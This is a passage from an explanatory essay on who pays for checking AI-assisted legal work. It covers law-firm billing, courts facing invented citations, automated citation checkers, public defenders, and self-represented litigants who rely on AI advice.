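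Many legal questions also have no single answer to prove. Heydari and Leowald use the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles or toy cars. For such questions, their system checks only whether the argument addresses every required point and whether each step follows from the one before.

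A structural check can detect when a brief skips a required part of a legal test, but not when it omits a case that changes how the court applies that part. For the ten-hour memo, formal checking might therefore verify a calculation or two, but the four-hour search would still be necessary.

### Who pays for the checking

If a firm bills by the hour, the client pays for the lawyer's checking time unless the firm writes some of it off. On the ten-hour memo, linked evidence would reduce the client's bill by about $1,280 at $349 an hour. If the firm charges a fixed fee, it keeps that saving but bears the loss when checking takes longer than expected. Companies with in-house lawyers pay for checking through salaries.

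Cheaper memos may not make disputes cheaper, however. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that clients pay for outcomes, such as winning a case, and that those outcomes depend on doing better than the other side. If both sides can produce more legal work for the same money, they may do that rather than spend less.

Curl and colleagues compare this with the shift to digital documents. Better searching could have made exchanging evidence cheaper, but there was also far more to search, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting or handing over too many documents. Average litigation costs at a group of large US companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though they acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitization caused the increase.

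Some of the work of checking citations falls on people who never chose to use AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), which *Is this Citation on Point?* discusses, a California appeals court declined to award sanctions to the opposing lawyers because they had not alerted it to the invented citations in the other side's papers. Lawyers who want compensation in such a case therefore have a reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own.

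Verification also burdens courts, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that this burden is growing because they receive more filings and each filing cites more authorities. Software can take over only part of this work. The best checker in that study had an *F1 score* of 68.8%. This score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, so a checker with 68.8% on both would get it.

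Court staff in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases each year, so spending even four minutes on each would take up to 2,000 hours. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. The people being sued bear the cost of these missed errors, and only 6% of them respond to the lawsuit.

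A legal aid office or public defender usually has no client to bill, so an hour spent checking is an hour taken from someone else's case. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defense in the United States. The interviewees said their use of AI was limited by cost, confidentiality, restrictive office norms and the poor quality of the tools. They saw the most promise in reviewing large volumes of digital evidence, where checking only a sample of the results can also save time.

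People who represent themselves spend their own time on checking, and they are usually the least able to do it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority mentioned checking the advice, usually by asking several models or posting it for strangers to assess, though others may have checked without writing about it. A person without legal training may be unable to tell whether a real case supports her argument, even with the right passage in front of her.
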